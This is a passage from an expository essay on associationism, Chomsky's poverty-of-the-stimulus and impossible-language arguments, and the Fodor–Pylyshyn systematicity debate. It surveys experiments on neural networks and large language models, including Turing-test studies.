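Because the unit only adds, it cannot do some simple tasks. Suppose it must respond to a light alone or a noise alone, but not to both together, a pattern logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. If the unit fires when its total reaches 1, the light and the noise each need a weight of at least 1. Together they give at least 2, so the unit also fires when both are present. No pair of weights works, so training cannot help. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same defect if light and noise are its only signals, although animals can learn to expect food after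 either of two signals but not after both.

Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). XOR is the easiest example to follow, but a perceptron can compute it if one of its association cells responds to the combination of inputs. Minsky and Papert therefore proved stronger results about machines whose association cells each receive input from only a limited part of the retina. Such a machine cannot determine, for instance, whether a figure is all in one piece.

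An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves XOR. The unit fires only when the light and the noise are both present, and it has a weight of −2. Either signal alone then gives a total of 1, and both together give 1 + 1 − 2, which is 0. Getting a machine to learn such a unit was difficult, because the delta rule needs a target for each unit it trains and nobody knows in advance what the middle units should do. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks could learn useful middle units by a method called backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed to that error.

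Language models learn by the same method, and their error has the same form. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Suppose that after "salt and" it gives "pepper" a probability of 0.7 and "vinegar" 0.2, and the text continues with "pepper". Training pushes each score in proportion to the observed value, which is 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for every other, minus the predicted probability. For "pepper" this is 1 − 0.7, an upward push of 0.3, and for "vinegar" it is 0 − 0.2, a downward push of 0.2. If the model had already given "pepper" 0.99, the push would be only 0.01, and the model would learn little from the word, just as Kamin's rats learned little from a shock they already expected.

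The likeness applies only to the language model's last step, though. In the conditioning experiments, the experimenters chose the signals in advance, such as a light or a noise, whereas the model's last step works on the output of many earlier layers. Training changes those layers too, so the model also learns what to treat as a signal.

### Is error correction still association?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the older conception of association, in which each pairing strengthens a link, with Rescorla and Wagner's, in which the link changes only to the extent that a prediction is wrong. Some theorists think Rescorla and Wagner's conception improves on the older one, while others think it is no longer a conception of association.

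Rescorla and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes regard the rule as an improvement. The animal still forms links from past experience alone, and it gains or loses them without weighing reasons. Researchers can even use the rule without assuming that the animal makes a prediction, treating the total as a convenient way to calculate what it will learn. Some philosophers go further and think the success of modern neural networks vindicates associationism.

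Jerry Fodor and the psychologist C. R. Gallistel think that error correction gives up what made associationism attractive, that it needed hardly anything except the pairings. A learner that corrects errors has to add up its expectations, compare the sum with what happened, and share out the difference. Gallistel also objects to any rule that builds up strength gradually. When he reanalysed the data for individual animals, he found that most of them learned abruptly, at different times, although the group averages rose smoothly. This counts more against Rescorla and Wagner's account of the speed of learning than against the idea that surprise drives learning.

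Kamin's and Rescorla's experiments refute associationism if it means that the strength of a link reflects how often two things have occurred together. In that sense, error correction is a different theory. But the name usually covers any theory in which past experience forms links, and error correction is one way of forming them. Hume's rules for finding causes show that he did not rely only on counting how often things occur together.

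None of this answers Kant's objection, because the total in Rescorla and Wagner's rule measures how strongly a rat expects a shock, and a rat can strongly expect one without judging that the light causes it.

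## Since 1957: Chomsky's Cartesian argument about language

In 1957 the psychologist B. F. Skinner published *Verbal Behavior*, in which he explained speech much as Thorndike had explained how cats learn to escape from boxes. A situation prompts a remark, and listeners' reactions make the speaker more or less likely to say it again. Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959, and King (2024) summarises his main objection in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*. Words like "stimulus" and "reinforcement" have exact meanings in experiments on rats and pigeons. If Skinner meant them exactly, his claims about speech were false, and if he meant them loosely, his claims explained no more than ordinary talk about what people want and believe.

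One of Chomsky's examples was a person looking at a painting. Skinner thought some subtle property of the painting would control the remark "Dutch". But the person might instead say that the painting clashes with the wallpaper, that it hangs too low, or that it reminds her of a camping trip. Skinner could attribute each remark to a different feature of the scene, but only after hearing it, so he could not predict what she would say.

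Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* also came out in 1957. Its argument that statistics could not distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse has held up less well. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text. The model grouped words into classes, so it could learn that words like "green" often come before words like "ideas" even if that pair never appeared in the text. It gave the grammatical string a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

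### Why Chomsky went back to Descartes

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky contrasted two models of how a child learns to speak. On the empiricist model, the child starts with senses that detect similarities and a few simple procedures for associating and generalising, and learns the rest by applying these to what it hears. On the rationalist model, the child starts with principles that fix the general form any grammar can take. Hearing speech activates these principles and lets the child work out which language it has to learn. Chomsky quoted Leibniz in support of the rationalist model.

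*Cartesian Linguistics* (1966) turned Descartes' speech test into a description of how people ordinarily talk. Chomsky identified three features of ordinary speech. It is unbounded, since people keep producing and understanding sentences they have never encountered. It is not controlled by stimuli, so neither a painting nor the room it hangs in determines what a visitor will say. Finally, it fits the situation, and other people can see that it does. A program that strung words together at random would have the first two features, but its remarks would fit the situation only by chance.

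Chomsky's theory of grammar explains only the first mark. A finite set of rules can yield endlessly many sentences if the rules apply to their own results, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". He never claimed to explain how people choose something appropriate to say, which he has repeatedly called a mystery.

### Forming a question

A child learning English hears "The girl can dance" and also "Can the girl dance?" She might conclude that people form questions by moving the first "can" to the front. She might instead conclude that they move the "can" that belongs to the main clause. For short sentences the two rules give the same result, but they come apart for "The girl who can swim can dance":

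- moving the first "can" gives "Can the girl who swim can dance?"
- moving the main clause's "can" gives "Can the girl who can swim dance?"

Speakers of English use the main-clause rule, which requires them to treat "the girl who can swim" as one unit, the subject, and pass over whatever is inside it. Linguists call this structure dependence. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had thirty children aged three to five ask a toy such questions. The children made many mistakes, but none came from moving the first verb.

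Chomsky argued that a person could go through much of life without hearing a sentence that shows which rule is right. King sets out this argument from the poverty of the stimulus as the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz reconstructed it in 2002. Children learn language either from data alone or with the help of innate principles. A learner who relies on data alone cannot learn anything for which the crucial evidence is missing. Children do learn such things, so they have the help of innate principles.

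Pullum and Scholz doubted that the evidence was missing. They searched back issues of the *Wall Street Journal* for sentences that would settle the matter, and estimated that a child encounters about 7,500 of them in three years, or seven a day. Few parents talk the way a newspaper is written, though, and when Geoffrey Sampson searched a collection of British English that includes parents talking with their children, he estimated one every ten days, or about 110 by a child's third birthday.

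Even 110 may be more than a child needs. The psychologist Amy Perfors and her colleagues modelled a learner that compares whole grammars. It can learn from simple sentences that a grammar built on phrases describes English more compactly than one built on word order, and then get the complicated question right without having heard one. Chomsky and his co-authors replied in 2011 that question formation was only an example for the general public, and that children know deeper principles they could not have learned. That may be true, but someone would still have to count what children hear for each of those principles.

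### Possible and impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull wrote an essay about ChatGPT for the *New York Times*. They called such programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and said that they learn possible and impossible human languages "with equal facility". An impossible language is one that no child could pick up in the normal way, such as a language that negates a sentence by putting a negative word after the third word, whatever the third word is.

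Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) explains Chomsky's reasoning. He thought that if people learned language the way they learn everything else, they would not favour some grammatical rules over others. A specialised ability would make some languages easy to learn and others impossible. So a learner that learns every language equally well cannot explain why human languages have the grammars they have.

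The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued the opposite that same month in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He said the models had learned grammar from text without innate grammar, which Chomsky's followers had long treated as hopeless. He also asked ChatGPT for more sentences like the one about colorless green ideas, and got grammatical but meaningless sentences such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly."

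The essay's only evidence for equal facility was a 2020 experiment in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained an older kind of network on partly reversed English. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Mission* (2024). They took BabyLM, a collection of English text meant to approximate what a child hears, and altered every sentence according to a rule. Some of the resulting languages shuffled the words, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence.

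The remaining languages changed how verbs show number. "They clean his very messy bookshelf" became "They clean P his very messy bookshelf" in the control language, where P marks a plural verb. In one of the altered languages, the marker came four words after the verb, following "bookshelf". In another, it came four tokens after the verb, splitting "bookshelf" between "books" and "helf".

For each language, they trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights, from scratch five times, each with a different starting point. They used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted new sentences in its language. A model with a perplexity of 20 does as well, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

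The models trained on ordinary English did best throughout. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, then shuffles that depended on sentence length, then shuffles within a small window of words. Reversed languages and displaced markers were only slightly harder than English. In a closer test of the markers, the models predicted them most confidently right after the verb, but also learned to predict them four words later. Kallini and colleagues then swapped parts of a model's internal activity between a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one. They found that every version tracked the subject's number in the same way, and the only difference was that the counting rule took longer to learn.

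Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, which first appeared online in 2025, cited this work, which they co-authored, as evidence that transformers have inductive biases that fit human language. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replied that only two kinds of altered language had been much harder to learn than English. One was a random shuffle, which leaves no word order to learn. The other was a shuffle that sets a different word order for each sentence length, so the model has to learn many languages at once, which any learner would find difficult. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, replied that every altered language was harder than English. The data support both descriptions, because the other altered languages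 were consistently harder than English, but only slightly.

*Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (Hunter, 2024) makes a more damaging objection. The displaced markers come closest to what Chomsky had in mind, since he says that grammars refer to phrases and never count words. But the control language puts its marker directly after the verb, and a learner can follow that rule without any knowledge of phrases. The experiment therefore compares a short distance between verb and marker with a long one. Testing Chomsky's claim would require comparing a rule that counts words with one that depends on a phrase, such as putting the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) includes Hunter's proposed language pairs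 among its topics for future work.

### Other languages and larger models

Kallini and colleagues had used only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small models on the same sentences in twelve languages, about 10 million words in the English version. The models found nearly every language easier to learn than its own scrambled versions, but they found Italian no easier than Italian with each pair of neighbouring words swapped. This pattern did not hold across languages. Ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder to learn than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

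Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no clear overall advantage for real languages. They applied six alterations to each of nine languages, and the real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Part of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues comes from the alterations. Yang and colleagues mostly shuffled, and Ziv and colleagues also found that swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder. But reversing the whole sentence and exchanging its first and third words each made seven of the nine slightly easier. Ziv and colleagues also split text into tokens differently and used other training settings, which they acknowledge could have affected the results of some comparisons.

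These results suggest that the models are hampered mainly by losing the information that nearby words give about one another, which full reversal preserves and shuffling does not. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested this with artificial languages of six symbols, where they could control exactly how far apart the mutually informative symbols were. For example, if three messages are written out together, one letter from each in turn, the two letters just before any letter give no information about it, and a reader has to look three back. GPT-2 small reached almost the best possible score on all of these languages, up to a distance of nine symbols, but took longer to do so as the distance grew.

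A preference for nearby connections is much closer to Hume's contiguity than to a universal grammar. It is also domain-general, since it would help with any sequence in which close things go together. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with word orders that are merely rare among the world's languages. The models learned them more slowly but eventually did equally well on some measures. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) point out that researchers have based their claims of a human-like bias largely on such differences in how much data a model needs.

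Model size also matters. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained much bigger models on Kallini and colleagues' altered languages. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was on each altered language than on the matching ordinary English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +83.9% | +91.8% | +39.3% |
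| Fixed shuffle for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +17.0% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | +30.3% | +15.0% | +10.1% |
| Reversal of part of the sentence | +9.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +1.2% |

For the rule that counts words, the largest model comes close to the "equal facility" of the 2023 essay. But Llama and Qwen had been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text before they were given the altered languages. They only had to learn the changes to a language they had already learned, as an English speaker does with pig Latin. The result is weak evidence about which languages a learner could acquire from nothing.

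People can manage this kind of puzzle too. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, Mariacristina Musso and her colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and Japanese, along with invented rules that depended on counting words. Futrell and Mahowald note that the volunteers learned the invented Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real kind. But activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, grew only as people mastered the real rules. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) argues that the brain-imaging evidence is narrower than many people assume. It also argues that Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because they did not derive it from any measure of which rules each language breaks.

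The essay was wrong that the models learn every language equally well, but so far the models' difficulties have not matched those Chomsky's theory predicts for children. Researchers also cannot settle the question by training children on shuffled English.

### What a child hears

King cites an estimate that children encounter about 10 million tokens a year. At that rate, a child would need about 1.8 million years to encounter the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5.

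A model trained on that much text shows that a learner can get a great deal of grammar from strings of words without anyone building grammar in. Millière (2024) notes in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning* that language models' judgments about which of two nearly identical sentences is grammatical mostly match people's, and that researchers can find grammatical features in a model's internal activity and change its behaviour by altering them. This is evidence against the view that statistical learning could never get that far. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about how children learn grammar from so little language, so a model trained on far more can't refute it.

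The models' need for so much text is not evidence for an innate grammar either. Bowers and Mitchell say one would expect this of a learner without human biases, and they are right that the models lack something, but that need not be an innate grammar. Children see what people are talking about, and they ask for things and get answers. They may also have better general ways of learning than a transformer has.

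Comparing models with children is fairer when the models are trained on about as many words as a child hears. Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has asked researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or in a harder version 10 million, which Yang and colleagues equate with the first two to five years of a child's life. In the first year the winning design did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Part of this was due to clever engineering, and the text was richer than what a toddler hears, since it included books, film subtitles and an encyclopedia. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) points out that the tests do not cover the biases that help children learn words. For example, a child who knows "cup" and hears an unfamiliar word will usually take it to name some other object in front of her.

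Results on Chomsky's own example are mixed. In 2018 the linguist Tom McCoy and his colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fitted both rules. The networks usually learned to move the first verb. Futrell and Mahowald report that in 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues got a model to learn the correct rule from the same data by training it to predict all of the text, whereas the earlier networks were trained only to produce the question. Rules about phrases help to predict many kinds of sentence, so a model that has to predict everything is more likely to learn them.

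In 2023, though, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on transcripts of real speech to children. The networks became good at predicting this speech, but their questions followed the wrong rule more closely than the right one, and three-year-olds do better. Either children bring more to the task than these networks do, or they get something from conversation that transcripts leave out, and the experiment cannot show which.

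Futrell and Mahowald conclude that innate biases may well exist but can be softer and more general than Chomsky assumed, making some grammars less likely without forbidding any. This moderate position is probably the best supported so far, though it lacks the sharp line between possible and impossible languages that made Chomsky's theory easy to test.

### Descartes' speech test today

Descartes asked only whether a speaker could answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, not how it had learned to talk. The nearest modern experiment is the one Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which.

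The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run controlled versions of the Turing test with hundreds of people. In a 2024 study, each judge talked to one partner for five minutes and then said whether it was human. The judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, real people 67%, and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns a user's remarks back into questions, 22%.

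In 2025 they used Turing's original design, in which the judge talks to a person and a program side by side and has to decide which is the person. A judge who guessed would pick the program 50% of the time. The 284 participants were students and people paid to take part online. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 with the same instructions was picked 56% of the time, and ELIZA 23%.

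Without the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 scored only 36%. Its knowledge was the same, but the judges often went by style and personality. A reply that is too polished or too well informed can give a machine away, though Descartes would hardly have counted that against it. Turing's game is therefore harder than Descartes' test in one way, since the machine has to hide what it is, but it is also easier because five minutes of small talk covers very little of "whatever anyone said".

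The models fit Chomsky's three marks unevenly. Their sentences are unbounded and mostly suit the occasion, but they are less clearly free from stimuli. A chatbot ordinarily produces text only when someone writes to it, and the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next token, which is then drawn at random. A follower of Descartes could say that such a program never decides to say anything. Hume would have doubted that people are so different. He argued in the *Enquiry* that people's actions follow from their motives and circumstances as regularly as natural events follow from their causes, and that we call an action free when it comes from what the person wants.

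## Since 1986: whether associative networks can handle structured thought

Many psychologists after Chomsky took children's mistakes as evidence that children learn rules. A child who has said "went" correctly for months may start saying "goed", which she has never heard from an adult. If an experimenter teaches her the made-up verb "rick", she will tend to say that a man "ricked" yesterday. In 1986, *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, by the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, described a network that behaves in much the same way and contains no rule.

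### A network that said "gived"

The network takes the sound of a verb and produces the sound of its past tense. Each of its 460 input units connects directly to each of its 460 output units. A unit stands for a combination of three features, one from a sound in the word and one from each of that sound's neighbours. For example, one input unit is active for "came" because the word has a vowel between two consonants that close off the mouth. When an output unit gives the wrong value in training, the learning procedure raises or lowers the weights from all the active input units by a fixed step.

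Rumelhart and McClelland assumed that children master the most common verbs first. They trained the network for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. The network did well on the first ten verbs, but for about twenty rounds after the new verbs were added, it favoured forms like "gived" over "gave" before slowly recovering.

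They also tested the network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, and it got more than 90% of the sound features right. It produced both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". They compared its behaviour to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from wax balls pressing on one another. A rule can describe the shape, but the wax contains no statement of the rule.

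In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism*, arguing that coding words as sets of three-sound pieces loses information. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight, and the two break up into the same set of pieces. The coding also makes unnatural rules easy to learn. The network could learn to reverse every word as readily as to leave it unchanged, though no language forms words by reversal.

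Sound alone does not determine a verb's past tense either. The past tense of "ring" is "rang" for a bell but "ringed" for surrounding a building, and the past tense of "wring" is "wrung". All three verbs sound the same in the present tense, so the network receives the same input for each. "Ringed" is regular because the verb comes from the noun "ring", and its sound does not indicate that origin.

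Pinker and Prince's most general objection is that nothing in the network stands for "any verb stem". Someone who knows the rule can add the past-tense ending to a verb unlike any she has heard, while the network can only use features the verb shares with those in its training. They counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs. For six of them, including "jump" and "pump", the network gave no clear answer, and for "mail" it produced "membled". The count is a little harsh, since in twelve of the 24 cases the network produced the right form alongside a wrong one.

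Pinker and Prince also traced the "gived" stage to the order of the training. The share of regular verbs in the training jumped from 20% to about 80% just before the mistakes began. In the records of children's speech they checked, regular verbs made up about half of the children's verbs at every stage.

These objections seriously damage the 1986 network, but most concern its coding, its training schedule and its lack of a middle layer. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a newer kind of network that reads words sound by sound, and it got nearly all the unseen regular verbs right. A year later Maria Corkery and her colleagues found that the network's answers for invented verbs matched people's less well than an older rule-based program's did.

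The evidence about people is also mixed. If people form the regular past tense with a rule that applies to any stem, the verb's sound and meaning should not matter, and we might expect children to acquire the rule suddenly. McClelland and Patterson answer that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and that both sound and meaning affect how people use it. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) judged that it was unclear who had won the debate, but that language researchers had absorbed the network's main ideas.

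### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The complaint about "any verb stem" is a special case of an argument Fodor and Pylyshyn published the same year in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They begin with systematicity. No native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book might be in that position, because a person can learn any line of the book without the others. They hold that thought is systematic too, since to understand a sentence is to have the thought it expresses.

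Their explanation is that if the two thoughts consist of the same parts arranged differently, anyone who can have one has what is needed to have the other.

Their next premise is that the only basic relation between the units of a network is causal. Suppose a unit labelled "it is cold and wet" has a link to a unit labelled "it is cold", so that activity in the first produces activity in the second. Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, so this only resembles an inference. The unit for "cold and wet" does not contain the unit for "cold". A computer that works on symbols, by contrast, can follow the instruction to write down P whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q". The expression contains P, and the instruction works for any P and Q, including ones the machine has never come across. In a network, training could establish the step from "cold and wet" to "cold"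 without establishing the step from "dark and windy" to "dark".

A defender of networks can answer that some networks have structured states. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that such a network implements a symbol system, as the circuits in a computer implement its program. The symbol system would be the psychological theory, and the network would only show how a brain might run it. So either the network fails to explain systematicity or, as *Systematicity redux* restates the point, it is no alternative to the theory it was meant to replace.

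Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumes connectionists avoid structured representations, when many had been trying to build them. In the scheme that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out around that time, the code for a thought is a sum of products. Let John be the pair of numbers (1, 2) and Mary the pair (3, 1). To mark someone as the lover, multiply each of their numbers by 1 and by 1. To mark someone as the beloved, multiply each by 1 and by −1. Then:

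- John as lover gives 1, 1, 2, 2
- Mary as beloved gives 3, −3, 1, −1
- "John loves Mary" is their sum, 4, −2, 3, 1
- "Mary loves John", worked out in the same way, is 4, 2, 3, −1

In the list 4, −2, 3, 1, which encodes "John loves Mary", no single number stands for John. But a network can find the lover by adding the two numbers in each half and dividing by two, which gives (1, 2), the code for John. Subtracting the second number from the first instead of adding them gives (3, 1), the code for Mary. A simple association of John with Mary would be the same whoever did the loving. This code gives "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" different numbers, and the network can find the lover in both by the same steps.

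Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the part representing John is not present in the sum as a word is present in a sentence, so it cannot cause anything. That seems too strict, because what the network does next depends on the sum, and the sum would have been different with someone else in John's place. Their better objection was that Smolensky had shown only that a network can be systematic, when he needed to explain why people always are. But the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has pointed out that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, since a grammar could include "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Both sides need a further assumption about which rules or weights a mind ends up with.

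Defenders of the language of thought hypothesis now claim less for it. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe it as a working hypothesis among competitors and allow that a mind may use maps and images as well as symbols. They note that the evidence for systematic thought comes mostly from how people talk and from introspection, so it does not cover babies or animals.

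### Birds, penguins and flying

Fodor applied the argument to Hume in *Hume Variations* (2003), arguing that linking the ideas of birds and flying is not the same as thinking that birds fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on associationism makes the same point with "green" and "toucan". An association between the two is a fact about someone's mind, and does not attribute greenness to any toucan. This is close to Kant's objection that association cannot produce a judgement.

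Negation illustrates the difference between association and structured thought. A child who keeps hearing that penguins don't fly hears "penguins" and "fly" together each time. If the strength of an association depends on how often two things occur together, each repetition strengthens her link between penguins and flying, even though she is learning that penguins don't fly.

Hume could answer that the thought of a bird flying is one complex idea rather than two ideas in a row. A mental picture of a flying gull already shows the gull flying, so nothing more has to join the ideas of gull and flight. This works for gulls, but it is much less clear what picture would express the thought that penguins don't fly. Porot and Mandelbaum observe that a picture of a park without rabbits can stand in for "there is no rabbit in the park", but it is equally a picture of a park without dogs.

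Some early language models failed in this way. In 2020 Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze gave models such as Google's BERT sentences with a missing word, and found that the models hardly distinguished "Birds can ..." from "Birds cannot ..." and were likely to complete both with "fly". Current models rarely make such a simple mistake, so it is hard to maintain that no model trained on which words go together can take account of "not".

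### Structure borrowed from language

In *Hume's Externalist Gambit*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck (2023) finds another reply in Hume, though she does not claim that it succeeds. On her reading, Hume finds the structure of thought in public language, whereas Fodor looks for it inside the mind. In Hume's account of general ideas, the word "triangle" connects a person's ideas of particular triangles, and numerals make reasoning about large numbers precise.

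In Clatterbuck's reading, Hume replies in the same three steps whenever someone says that association cannot provide some feature of thought. He doubts that people have as much of the feature as the critic supposes, argues that association provides more of it than the critic expects, and attributes the rest to language. Clatterbuck cites experiments by the psychologist Gary Lupyan and colleagues in which people learned to sort things into new categories more easily when the categories had names.

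The proposal suits language models well, because they learn almost entirely from public language. But "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so a mind that only associated words could not learn the difference from hearing them. It would have to be sensitive to order and grammatical role before language could give it any structure. The proposal also seems to imply that animals without language should think less systematically than people. Porot and Mandelbaum mention baboons, which track who outranks whom in their troop and may be able to extend the ranking without limit, but they call the evidence controversial.

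### "Jump twice"

For thirty years both sides argued mostly from principle. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test made up of about 20,000 commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "jump and run" means JUMP RUN. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

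When Lake and Baroni chose the training commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. In the "jump" test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself, along with the full range of commands for walking, running and looking. A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean can work out "jump twice" at once. The best network got 1.2% of such commands right. When "turn left" was the command shown only by itself, the best score was about 90%, probably because turning left is also part of many other commands. Networks trained on short sequences of actions got only about a fifth of the longer ones right.

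Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted exactly this failure, and it was striking that a network could be nearly perfect on one test and do very badly on the other.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a network that mostly overcame this problem, more through changes to its training than to its design. They gave a standard transformer a new miniature language in each of about 100,000 rounds, so memorising what a word meant in one round did not help in the next. In each round it saw a few instructions with their answers and had to carry out new ones made from the same words. After training, it could pick up a new language from the examples alone, without any change to its weights.

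Twenty-five people saw 14 examples of instructions in an invented language, along with the rows of coloured circles that the instructions stood for. If "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant three times, "dax fep" stood for three red circles. The people got about 81% of the new instructions right, and the network got about 82%.

The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving each word one circle. Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the answers it trained on, so they are weaker evidence than its score for correct answers. With the same kind of training, the network failed on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands in SCAN, but on all of the longer sequences.

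A group including the computer scientist Kristian Kersting argued in 2025 that this success depends on a very narrow set-up and that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge still stands. Lake and Baroni did train the network for the ability they then tested. But people also spend years in situations that reward them for using old words in new combinations, so this training does not make the network's ability fake.

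Large models did as well without special training. In 2022 Denny Zhou and his colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into simpler ones and solve those first. It got at least 99% of SCAN right, including the longer sequences. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it got only 16% of the longer sequences right.

### Rule or resemblance

A correct answer does not show how a model reached it. Someone who turns "friquish" into "friquishness" may be following a rule for words ending in "-ish", or may be thinking of similar words such as "selfishness" and "foolishness". To tell these apart, Valentin Hofmann and his colleagues (2025) used adjectives with no settled noun form in English, such as the invented word "cormasive", which could become "cormasivity" or "cormasiveness". They fitted two simple programs to the text on which the language model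 GPT-J had trained. One program learned rules, and the other relied on similarity to stored words. They then compared the programs' guesses with GPT-J's.

For the regular endings both programs matched GPT-J equally well, and for the unsettled ones the similarity program matched it much better. GPT-J was also more confident about a familiar adjective the more often the particular word had appeared in its training, even where the ending is completely regular, whereas a rule would apply equally however often the word had appeared. Pinker and Prince made the same point about the much smaller 1986 network. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is small by present standards, so the result may not hold for the strongest current models.

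There is good evidence for something like rules as well. Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3, a model with 70 billion weights, short sequences of arbitrary words in a pattern such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. Some parts of the network represented each word by its place in the pattern, whatever the word was. Later parts computed which place came next, and others then retrieved the word that filled it. When the researchers copied the activity of these parts from one prompt into another, the model's answer changed as they had predicted. A place that any word can fill is very close to the variable that Pinker and Prince could not find.

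Other experiments deal with how a model keeps track of who has which property. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Bangkok. They found that each person and the matching city shared a pattern of activity that worked as a kind of tag. When they exchanged the tags, the models answered that Alice lived in Bangkok. A mere association among the four names could not be switched like this, because it would not include who lives where. At least for simple facts in a short text, the tags do what Fodor said association could not.

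The knowledge a model stores in its weights can be much less orderly. Lukas Berglund and his colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, 79% of the time. Given the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right only 33% of the time. This is a failure of memory, not of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. They claimed that anyone who can think one of the two thoughts can think the other, not that anyone who knows a fact can recall it from either name. Models have no trouble with the reversed question when the fact is in the prompt.

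### What is left of the 1988 argument

This research gives little reason to reject the premise that thought is systematic. People made mistakes on about a fifth of the instructions in Lake and Baroni's invented language, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could attribute these to lapses in attention or memory.

The evidence goes against their inference that networks lack structure because their links are only causal. The wires in a computer are also only causal links, yet computers process structured representations. Researchers have now found parts and roles in the activity of trained networks, and have changed the networks' answers by swapping them. In 1988 it was reasonable to say that nobody had shown how such structure could arise from training, but it no longer is.

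Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that these networks therefore implement a symbol system. Pinker and Prince point out that a program describes exactly, at its own level, what a computer does. If a network implements symbols in this sense, the symbolic description should be exact too. It may come close for Llama 3 on patterns like ABA, but it does not for GPT-J on new nouns, because the frequency of single words keeps affecting the result. Pinker and Prince also allowed for an intermediate case, in which networks lead to a new account of what the symbols are, and large models seem to belong there.

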